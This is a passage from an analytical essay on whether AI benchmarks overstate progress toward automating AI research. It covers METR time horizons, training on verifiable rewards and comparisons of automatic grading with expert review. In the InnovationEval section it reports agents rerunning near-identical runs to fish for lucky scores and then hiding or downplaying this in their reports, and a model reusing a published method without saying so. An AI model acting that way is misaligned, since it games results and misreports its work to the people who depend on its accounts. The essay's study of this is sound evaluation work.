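Much of this work must be repeated for every new model. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of two models just to get good performance out of them. The tasks also need replacing as models improve. By February 2026 even METR's expanded set was nearly saturated, and METR concluded that it would have to design longer tasks. With so few long tasks left that models could fail, each one strongly affected the results. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed one model's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

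### What the existing tests cover

Most evaluations of AI on AI research use automatic scores. Kirgis and colleagues list 31 benchmarks and experiments and class 22 of them (71%) as automatically verifiable. Language models grade another five, and people review the results of the remaining four. The list is not a random sample, and its compilers were arguing for a new kind of human review, so the exact percentage means little. Counting tasks instead of projects would probably raise the percentage, since MLE-bench alone has 75 contests, while one of the four human-reviewed projects submitted just three papers.

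*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranks evaluations by the strongest claim each can support. Level 1 evaluations show only that the output looks like research, and level 2 evaluations show that it is correct on a defined task. Level 3 adds evidence about how the system worked, level 4 relates the system's results to human performance or judgement, and level 5 would show a real contribution to science. Most of the evaluations the paper ranks are at level 2, and none is at level 5. RE-Bench is scored by a program but reaches level 4 because it compares AI with human experts under controlled conditions. Automatic scores can therefore support fairly strong claims, but only about the tasks they cover.

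Agent benchmarks cover the wider economy narrowly. Wang and colleagues used a language model to match 43 of them, with 72,342 tasks, to the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database of jobs. The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, although 88% of its work is digital. They attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that builders favour work with clear instructions and easily verified results. Because AI research involves a lot of programming, the emphasis on computing distorts forecasts of its automation less. The neglect of management is a bigger problem for these forecasts, since someone has to set a research team's goals and allocate its resources.

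*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 general work activities and found at least one benchmark for 24 of them. "Developing objectives and strategies" had two, one of which was the bar exam for American lawyers. The count of 24 is generous, because it includes "assisting and caring for others", to which several general-knowledge exams were assigned.

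Within AI research, the biggest gap in evaluation seems to be choosing the question. *InquiTree* (2026) points out that benchmarks with real experiments usually fix the scientific goal in advance, while benchmarks of research ideas usually end with a written plan that nobody carries out. *EXP-Bench* (2025) covers the steps from designing an experiment to drawing conclusions, but it starts from a given question and leaves out finding a gap in the literature. Evaluations that grade ideas often rely on substitutes for quality. Zhang and colleagues describe a benchmark that estimates whether a plan is feasible from how often other papers cite work related to its steps. This is easy to compute, but a much-cited method may still fail in a given plan. A 2024 study that asked experts instead needed 104 researchers to compare three groups of 49 ideas, and they rated the ideas before anyone had tried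 them.

Benchmarks include only small-scale versions of large experiments. In one RE-Bench task, an agent must find the best balance between a model's size and its number of training steps, using trial runs with less than a fiftieth of the final run's computing power. AI companies face much the same problem when they use small runs to plan large ones, but the task takes eight hours and its final run is tiny by commercial standards. In one standard MLE-bench setting, an agent gets a single GPU for 24 hours. A benchmark that outsiders can afford to rerun must be small, so it cannot test whether a model would use a month's computing budget well.

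Evaluations cover the interpretation of results better, but mostly where the answer is already known. Some benchmarks compare an agent's choice of variables and statistical methods with choices that experts consider defensible. DiscoveryBench compares the agent's final hypothesis with a reference answer. Llama 3 scored 11.5 on it without the data and 12.1 with it, so a matching hypothesis is weak evidence that a model has interpreted the data. A new finding has no reference answer. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems built for automated research and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% report any method of checking that their results are new.

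### METR's tasks as an example

Kwa and colleagues were unusually open about how METR's time-horizon tasks differ from real work. They list five systematic differences:

- A program does all the scoring, which restricts the form of the answers and leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements.
- No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents.
- Few tasks depend on using a limited resource well.
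- Very few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

Cost partly explains which evaluations were built. Kwa and colleagues say they kept their tasks forgiving partly because this made it cheaper to measure how long people took. They add that realistic long tasks often have success criteria so complex that people would have to grade them. Their hand-graded experiment covered only five software issues.

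Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how far METR's tasks were from real work. Two contractors and a researcher labelled the tasks in RE-Bench and in HCAST, which supplies most of the longer tasks, for 16 "messiness" factors, each worth one point. A task gets a point if, for example, a mistake could do irreversible damage, the situation is novel, or the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer. The mean score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

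These ranges don't overlap. A forecaster who wanted a more realistic sample could give more weight to the messiest tasks in METR's set, but that wouldn't show how agents perform on a task with a messiness score of 12. Agents do worse on the messier tasks in the set, though they have improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, and a forecaster has to assume that this pattern continues for tasks that score above 8.

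The score is rough because it gives every factor equal weight, even though competing against an adversary may matter much more than having to look something up. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the factors partly because they expected them to cause trouble for current models, so a high score may exaggerate how hard a task will be for later models.

Witkin criticises how METR measured the time humans take to complete tasks. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks, had only about three successful attempts per HCAST task, and paid by the hour, which somewhat rewards slowness. Witkin concludes that the graph of time horizons "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, because a uniform error in the human times would not change the doubling time. Witkin replies that the errors probably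 vary with task length, since specialists might shorten the long tasks much more than the short ones. Kwa and colleagues checked how random errors in the human times would affect their forecast, but that check cannot detect errors that vary systematically with task length.

### Why builders prefer automatic scores

Academics need results on many models for a paper, and other groups are more likely to adopt a benchmark they can afford to run. Independent evaluators have to keep up with a stream of new models. AI companies have an even stronger reason to prefer automatic scoring, because a team may run a test dozens of times while developing a single system and can use the scores for training as well as measurement. *EXP-Bench* suggests using its tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores of its own attempts. Funders probably have a similar preference, since a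 benchmark can be reused after a grant ends, whereas a panel of experts has to be paid again.

Automatic tests also have a scientific advantage over expert judgement, since anyone can rerun them and get roughly the same result. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. Kirgis and colleagues cite these results as a reason not to rely on ordinary peer review. Their alternative avoids inexpert reviewers, but its reviewers know that an AI wrote the paper and may prefer their own approach to the question.

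To measure a trend, a forecaster also needs to run the same test on old and new models. This is easy with a fixed set of tasks and a grading program. A shadow evaluation is harder to repeat because once the original paper comes out, later models could find the answer online or in their training data. One of the two original papers is already out. New papers can replace the old ones, but then a change in scores may reflect a change in the questions.

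Reusable tests have a similar problem. Witkin, who is outside METR, used its public code to identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks behind the first time horizons. Solutions were public for eleven of the groups, and the tasks themselves were public for another ten, so some models may have seen them in training.

Together, these decisions can produce selection bias, even though each makes sense for the person making it and none requires wanting AI to look good.

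### A comparison with genetics

Biologists have measured a similar effect in their field. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) asked why most research concentrates on a small minority of human genes. They found that they could predict fairly accurately how many papers had been published on a gene from a handful of its chemical, physical and biological properties and from knowledge about related genes in laboratory species. The same information also predicted when the first paper appeared and how much US government funding the gene's research received. Some of these properties, such as the amount of a gene's product that cells make, affect how easy the gene is to study. Many of the neglected genes had strong links to disease.

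Geneticists had two advantages in detecting this bias. They have a nearly complete list of human genes, so they can count the ignored ones, and surveys of the whole genome can link a gene to a disease even if nobody has studied that gene closely. For AI research, the closest equivalent to the gene list is Epoch AI's set of about sixty tasks, with its subjective ratings. There is also no independent measure of how much each task contributes to progress.

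In genetics, the neglect also continued after many of the technical obstacles were gone, because new research tends to build on earlier work. AI benchmarks may have the same problem, since many reuse older material. Cheaper ways to grade research judgement would make new kinds of tests possible, but someone would still have to choose to build them.

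## Why tasks that are cheap to check improve fastest

Uneven coverage biases a forecast only if AI does better, or improves faster, on the tasks that benchmarks cover. There is good reason to expect this, since AI companies train their models on many tasks of the same kind. Both the companies and benchmark builders choose tasks because a program can grade them.

### Training on automatic rewards

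A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, describes this as a kind of imitation, because it pushes the model to recreate patterns in text that people mostly wrote. *Reinforcement learning* works differently. The model gets a problem, tries to solve it and receives a reward that depends on the result. If a program calculates the reward, researchers call the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). For a maths problem *x* with the known answer *a*(*x*), the reward for a response *y* is

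$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ matches } a(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training then changes the model slightly to make responses like the rewarded ones more likely, and the process repeats. Nobody has to read the responses. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues trained a small model on about 61,000 graded responses in roughly three hours. METR's engineers needed 3.5 minutes to grade a coding attempt. At that rate, grading the 61,000 responses by hand would have taken about 3,600 hours.

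Programming tasks can be checked with tests instead of an answer key. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 tasks, 1,000 of which required a change to a real codebase. To earn the reward, the model had to make certain failing hidden tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed. After training, its scores on six outside benchmarks were 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points higher. On one of these, which consists of multi-hour builds, it completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1.

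The model learned something that works beyond its training tasks, but all six benchmarks test coding. A company can use the same kind of grader to reward a model during training, to decide which version to keep, and to publish a score. Even if no test answers leak, the published score measures performance on the kind of work that developers have optimised for most, so it may be a poor guide to work that has no grader.

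METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggested this as a partial explanation for why AI slowed developers down in an experiment that included many tasks of about an hour, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about that length. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the people who maintain the code would often not accept changes that pass automatic tests.

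### Ease of checking as a predictor

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turns this into a general rule: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that help:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks quality.
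- The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

A sudoku has most of these properties. A new diet does not, because anyone can propose one in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. A new architecture for a frontier model is closer to the diet, since a full test requires a long and expensive training run. Preparation, such as writing a thorough set of tests, can make some checks easier. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, made a similar argument in November 2025, emphasising that an AI must be able to practise by starting again, making many attempts and getting an automatic reward for each.

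The mechanism is plausible, but Wei's evidence for the rule has its own selection problem. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, but also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Because there are so few of those benchmarks, the record can show that AI masters many easily checked tasks, but not that it does worse on tasks that are harder to check.

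### Checking during the work

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave a more detailed account in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026; SWE stands for software engineering). Easy checking helps developers train a model, and it also helps the model while it works. The model can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and continue for days. Because the tests catch mistakes, a bad decision usually wastes some time instead of ruining the project.

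Greenblatt thinks models have a large advantage on tasks they can check themselves. On tasks that developers can grade in training but the model can't easily check as it works, he thinks performance is much closer to that on tasks nobody can check easily. The estimates below are for horizons at 50% success. The last column converts them into time, assuming horizons double every four months.

| Kind of task | Horizon compared with METR's tasks | Difference in time |
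|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas | About 20 times longer, with over 100 times plausible | 17 months ahead, or 27 at 100 times |
| Randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies | 2 to 3 times shorter | 4 to 6 months behind |

If these estimates are right, treating METR's tasks as typical of the work inside AI companies will make a forecast a few months too early, and extrapolating from impressive demonstrations of software that is easy to check will make it nearly two years too early.

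Greenblatt bases the factor of 20 on a few demonstrations rather than a fitted curve, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, some hacking results, and his own experiments. In two of those, AI worked on software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years. Greenblatt estimates that it did 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, although the code quality was low. The essay doesn't identify the projects, and the human times are guesses. It estimates that the horizon on such tasks in March was between a month and several years, and much lower at 90% success. It gives no data for the factor of 2 to 3.

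Another part of the basis was *MirrorCode*, a then unreleased benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. Models must rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code and match their output exactly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to complete a task that would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The same model led the benchmark with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but every model failed the most complex programs, which are just as easy to check. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone from METR says that MirrorCode turned out to be less representative of METR's existing tasks. The factor of 20 therefore compares different kinds of software as well as different ways of checking it.

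OpenAI's data on its own research allow a rough test of the smaller factor. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting the time-horizon curve to these figures gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so it doubled about every five months. METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for one model in 2026, so the gap might be larger than threefold. But OpenAI and METR may differ greatly in how they estimate how long tasks take humans, and METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers shows that this alone could account for the gap. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which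 would make progress look slower than it is.

### How much of AI research is cheap to check

Not much of current AI research is both cheap to check and light on new ideas, in Greenblatt's view. Some parts come close:

| Part of AI research | Can AI check it cheaply? |
|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment | Yes, by comparing it with a slow but correct version at small scale |
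| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes |
| Trying out prompts and scaffolds | Yes, if a good and cheap benchmark exists |
| Building environments for reinforcement learning | Unclear, because flaws are hard to spot and may or may not matter |
| Optimising full-scale training runs | Often not, because checking requires expensive experiments |
| Most machine-learning research | No, because it takes large experiments, or judgement to choose ideas and interpret results |

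Being easy to check may not help much if a task needs ideas. Greenblatt also gave the AI a research task that was easy to check, but people had already optimised its starting point well. The AI made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, compared with months' worth on the software projects. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was poor at deciding which ideas to investigate.

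### Work that many people could share

A commenter on the essay offered a different explanation for the very long horizons. Suppose a company had unlimited staff, but each person could work on a project for only *T* hours before handing it over. The commenter measures a task by the shortest *T* that would still let the company finish it. When people rebuild an existing program, *T* can be short. A newcomer can pick one failing test, look at what the original program does, fix the failure and leave, and the other tests will catch most of what the fix breaks. Searching for security holes is also easy to divide, because different people can look in different places.

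By this measure, AI's horizon on such tasks might be a few days or a week instead of months or years. The flaws in the results also fit this explanation, since a long relay of newcomers would write messy code and make many mistakes wherever there were no tests. The commenter thinks this matters more than training for the longest tasks.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that the AI needed only a budget between 1% and 100% of what a person would cost, not unlimited labour. AI may also become unusually good at handovers, since it can absorb written notes very quickly. If AI could do a large project as a relay of one-week shifts, that might speed up AI research a lot.

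Under both explanations, benchmarks will make AI look more capable than it is. If training is the main cause, companies can improve AI at further parts of research by building graders for them. But if the main cause is that easily checked tasks are also easy to divide, more graders will help less with work that one person has to understand as a whole, such as redesigning a training method.

To tell whether training or ease of division better explains the pattern, evaluators need tasks for which the two explanations lead to different predictions. A program built around one intricate algorithm can be quick to test but hard to write piece by piece. Summarising five hundred papers is easy to divide, but judging the summaries takes experts. If AI did well on the algorithm and badly on the summaries, that would favour training, and the reverse would favour division. Researchers could measure how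 well each task divides by having people work on it in relay, replacing each person after a day. They could also give one model the same task with and without access to tests, or compare a model before and after training. The Kimi experiment compared a model before and after training and found gains even on multi-hour builds, so training does matter, but it did not vary how easily the tasks divide.

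### Why the forecast still moved earlier

Greenblatt's probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%, even though little of that research is easy to check. It rose partly for reasons unrelated to checking. Several new models did better than expected on ordinary benchmarks, and companies were about to use much more computing power for training. Results on easily checked tasks also contributed. These tasks are hard for people, so success on them may indicate high general ability. Progress on them also seemed to be faster than exponential, and the results depended on scaffolds that most users did not have, which suggests that models can do more than their usual performance indicates.

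The long horizon on easily checked tasks is weaker evidence of general progress than it looks. Greenblatt had expected it to be about 4 times as long as the horizon on METR's tasks, but it was 20 times as long. A general improvement that lengthened both horizons by the same factor would leave this ratio unchanged, so the surprise is mostly evidence about the effect of easy checking. Assuming a four-month doubling time, a forecaster who counted the fivefold surprise as general progress would make the forecast date about nine months earlier, possibly for no good reason. The better results on METR's own tasks don't have this problem.

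Faster-than-exponential progress may not carry over to research soon either. It depends on a model noticing and correcting its own mistakes, which tests make easy. In research, the model may have to realise that a promising result comes from a bug. That takes judgement, which Greenblatt thinks is improving much more slowly than other abilities. One possible reason is that judgement comes mostly from pretraining (the stage where a model learns to predict the next word), where progress may be two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If so, a gain that takes 4 months elsewhere would take 8 to 12 months for judgement.

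AI could still speed up the research that leads to full automation, though Amdahl's law limits the speedup. Judgement is one likely bottleneck, since OpenAI reported in September that people still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. Greenblatt expects bottlenecks too, but thinks much current progress comes from fairly unoriginal work, so a very fast AI engineer with mediocre judgement could help a lot.

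That help might fade. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* suggests that AI takes the easiest improvements first. Its examples come from Karpathy's automated research project, in which agents found real gains by adjusting constants, and even by changing random seeds, but were timid about open-ended ideas. Jang adds in *Underdetermination at the frontier* that researchers can't easily tell whether a bottleneck exists until they run into it. The models' broad gains are therefore better support for the move to earlier dates than the projects whose results are easy to check.

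### From checkable tasks to judgement

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks might also improve a model's judgement, which would narrow the gap. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 models trained with reinforcement learning against the models they came from. Accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the areas covered by training and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. They then trained a small model separately on maths, code, and questions from fields such as law and medicine. Skill transferred between maths and code, but not from either to the less structured questions. Even those questions mostly have known answers, so the results provide little direct evidence about research judgement.

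Yin and colleagues found more transfer. They trained copies of a small model with different prompts and rewards, then gave them open-ended requests and measured how often a language model judge preferred their answers. The score was 4.3% before training, 29.9% after training on automatically graded maths, and 61.2% after training on chat prompts with a reward model that imitates human preferences. Maths training produced almost half as much gain as chat training. More checkable data did not seem to help, since a similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts scored 30.3%. Both kinds of training improved maths performance by about the same amount.

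The studies may disagree because they started from different models. Yin and colleagues mainly used a model that had only learned to predict text, so almost any training could teach it to answer requests better. The original models in Hu and colleagues' comparison had already had further training, which left less room for easy gains. Companies' leading models have also had further training, but they are far larger than any model tested in either study. Writing a single reply that is pleasant to read is also a very different task from choosing a good experiment.

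Judgement could be improving without anyone noticing. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models released over three years on the same task, reproducing an experiment from a well-known AI safety paper. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, so a pass-or-fail test would have shown a sudden jump, but a checklist of 14 requirements showed steady progress from GPT-3.5 onward. The author argues that in 2023 the task would have looked impossible to grade automatically, because the attempts were too poor for a checker to tell apart. This is only one task, and the models may have learned about it in training because the safety paper dates from 2018, but the result is still a good reason not to treat repeated failures as a lack of progress.

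Developers can also turn some tasks that require judgement into tasks a program can check. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) does this by having a model choose among given answers to an open-ended request. A company could train a model the same way to pick the better of two research plans, but it would first have to carry out enough plans to know which were better.

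## Cheap scores compared with costlier evidence

Training and test-building both favour work that a program can grade, so automatic scores should be higher than the scores experts would give the same work. A *double-scored sample*, a set of outputs graded both automatically and by experts, can show how much higher. Because both grades apply to the same outputs, easier tasks or a stronger model can't explain a difference between them. METR has published two such samples, both of computer code.

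### The same code graded twice

In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. Claude passed the maintainers' tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged whether a maintainer could accept it without substantial extra work. None met that standard, including the four that had passed every test.

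All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, three had poor documentation, and one did not properly resolve the issue. Attempts that failed the tests had sloppy formatting and weak documentation about as often as attempts that passed. In this small sample, passing the tests was a decent sign that the code worked, but almost no sign that it met the maintainers' other standards.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt acceptable, about a third of the time the issues had originally taken. Such an attempt is therefore better counted as partial progress than as either finished or worthless. METR calls the 26 minutes a very rough estimate, and both projects have unusually high standards.

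In March 2026 METR published a larger comparison, this time with four real maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Most had passed the automatic grader, but METR included 31 that had failed, in case the grader was rejecting good work. That seems to be rare, since the grader had wrongly rejected a change on only one of 27 issues. METR therefore counted every change that failed the grader as one a maintainer would reject.

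Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%.

After this adjustment, the automatic scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores, with a standard error of 2.7. (The true value usually lies within two standard errors of an estimate.) The maintainers' scores also improved more slowly, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. METR repeated the analysis in several ways:

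| Version of the comparison | Level gap in points (standard error) | Slope gap in points a year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| One project, Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| Another project, scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| No adjustment for inconsistent maintainers | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |

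### Why the level gap is the firmer result

The level gap is about nine standard errors from zero and appears in every version. It also stays nearly the same if a change counts as passing when a maintainer considers it more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

The adjustment is the least certain part. It rests on only 47 human-written changes, so the 68% figure could easily be seven points off, and METR's standard errors don't include this uncertainty. The gap would still be large, at about 20 points if the true figure were 61% and about 27 if it were 75%.

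The gap is harder to interpret as a measure of the models' abilities. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems, such as ignoring a project's style. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had been a problem in every passing attempt in the earlier study.

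The slope gap is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 20 points a year. METR's figures imply that the automatic scores rose by about 28 points a year, so the maintainers' scores might have risen just as fast or only about a quarter as fast, a range too wide to be of much use to a forecaster.

The result also depends heavily on one model. GPT-5 was the only one of the five that did not lead the benchmark when it came out, and its code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models. It was also one of the newest, so its poor reviews pulled down the end of the trend. Leaving it out cuts the slope gap from 9.6 points to 4.1, and the standard error is then three times as large as the estimate. In scikit-learn the gap has the opposite sign.

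The unadjusted slope gap is misleading, although it looks more convincing because it is more than three standard errors from zero. Without the adjustment, a model whose work was as good as the human contributors' would score 68% with the maintainers and 100% with the automatic grader. The gap would therefore widen as models approached human quality, even if they met the maintainers' standards perfectly.

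A milder version of this problem affects the main result. The automatic score averaged about 57% and the adjusted maintainers' score about 33%, or 58% as high. If that ratio had been the same for every model, the gap between the two scores would have widened by about 12 points a year just because more changes passed the grader. The measured increase was slightly smaller, at 9.6 points a year, so there is no sign that maintainers accepted a shrinking share of the changes that passed.

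Both METR samples consist entirely of issues that came with tests. They show how much a grader overlooks on tasks that have one, but provide no evidence about tasks without one. METR notes that issues with many tests may be more clearly defined than ordinary ones. The gap on ordinary programming could therefore be larger, and the gap on research larger still, but further review of these samples would not show whether either is true.

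### Messier tasks

The messiness ratings from METR's original time-horizon paper are slightly more informative because they allow a comparison between different kinds of task. Kwa and colleagues found lower success on messier tasks but no clear difference in the rate of improvement.

METR's reviewers had a similar impression in August 2025. They saw Claude make decent but incomplete progress on documentation, tests and code quality, and thought these skills might be improving as fast as the ability to write working code, but from a lower starting point.

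This is the best evidence so far for equal slopes, but all of it comes from tasks defined clearly enough for a program to grade. In real research, sometimes nobody can yet say what a good result would look like.

### Whole research projects

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's attempt to test AI agents on the whole process of inventing a method. The agents had to develop a new way to train a language model after it has learned to predict text. This meant choosing an idea, writing the code, running experiments, interpreting the results and deciding when to stop. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The two agents in the main test, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the paper and had no internet access.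 Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat.

Fable 5 did not improve on the existing method. Sol improved on it slightly, apparently by copying older techniques. On a generous reading, its improvement was 35% as large as SDPO's. But Sol's method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and left out gains made in ways that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%.

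The agents had also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and taking advantage of lucky ones. If chance variation in a run's score has a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true score, even if the method does nothing. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report.

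A program could measure how well each trained model performed, but people still had to check where the improvement came from, whether the idea was new and whether the comparison was fair. This is a problem for the idea that companies can replace research judgement with many automatically scored experiments, because when an agent tries many things and reports the best result, that result will often be due to luck.

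Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the work, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper. None of the three models matched the original result, so the models had trouble making the idea work as well as coming up with it.

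InnovationEval is a single task, so it can't show how often agents would fail on other research questions. It also gives no trend over time, although Owen and Bye think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The task sets a high bar by comparing agents' work with SDPO, an idea that worked well enough for people to publish it. Nobody knows how many human researchers would find anything as good with the same starting code and 3,000 GPU-hours. Giving several people the same assignment would be a fairer test, but it would cost far more.

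According to METR (2026), most of the good benchmarks in which agents optimise AI training report either no human result or only what people achieved in 8 or 40 hours. An agent that beats an 8-hour attempt may still be far behind a team that has worked on the problem for months.

*ResearchGym* covers more projects with older models. An agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each of five research problems. It beat the starting method in only 1 of the 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. It stopped making much progress after about nine hours. The original papers' evaluation programs graded the work. So models can do badly on research even when a program grades it, and the difficulty must lie partly in how long and open-ended the task is.

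The one success beat the human solution to a problem from a paper that a leading conference had highlighted, and a company might be happy with that result. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 15 chance of such a result, 15 attempts would produce at least one about 64% of the time. But the company would have to recognise the success among the failures, and InnovationEval shows that agents can make this harder.

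More recent models still fall short on ordinary work despite high benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tested six models on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its capabilities index. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building frontier models, so the tasks are only partly like those at an AI company. But the result makes it unlikely that the gaps in the older studies have disappeared.

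### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has much better access to real AI research. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports the success rates mentioned earlier, 79% for watching training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Those figures cover August to mid-October and count only work that agents did without human help.

Ease of checking alone can't explain that difference. The tasks may also differ in length, in how much an agent must know about OpenAI's systems, and in how fast the code has to be. To isolate the effect of checking, a company would have to compare tasks that were alike in these other ways.

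For an earlier report in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It updated the method for November. The tasks are real, but a program still grades them, and the difficulty of verifying a task still influences whether it counts. If the classifier could not judge a fifth of the tasks, a reported success rate of 46% could mean a true rate anywhere from 37%, if all the uncertain tasks had failed, to 57%, if all had succeeded.

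In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Forecasters should count these tasks as failures, or at best partial successes, when predicting research without people, but should include them when predicting how much AI speeds up a researcher. The November comparison includes only tasks that agents finished alone.

Even so, better agents may not account for the whole rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. If 30% of delegated tasks were like monitoring and 70% like the difficult coding, agents would succeed at 41% of them. If the proportions were reversed, they would succeed at 63% without having improved at either kind. OpenAI's comparison holds estimated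 length fixed, but the mix of tasks within each length band can still change.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction if researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time, though high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents did.

OpenAI's interviews with its researchers add some expert judgement to these scores. The researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage over AI in ideas. These are anecdotes from company employees, but they concern research judgement and ideas,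 which benchmarks mostly miss, and they suggest that AI is improving there too.

### A much larger gap at 80% success

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the OpenAI data and similar data from Google to argue that forecasters have greatly overestimated AI. Naam compares the companies' internal results with the time horizons implied by the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the implied horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 equals about 20 months of progress. Naam attributes part of the overestimate to selection, because evaluators need tasks they can mechanically mark as successes or failures.

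Naam also finds that the gap is growing. Fitting the curve from METR's time-horizon paper to OpenAI's two length bands gives a similar result. The 50% horizon more than doubles between March and October, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. A forecaster could conclude from the same four percentages that AI is improving almost as fast as it is on benchmarks, or hardly at all.

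The 80% figures are far less reliable, though, because no success rate in the two bands is above 46% and the curve has to extend far beyond the data. If agents had completed 48% of the shorter tasks in October instead of 46%, their 80% horizon would be about 26 minutes instead of 16.

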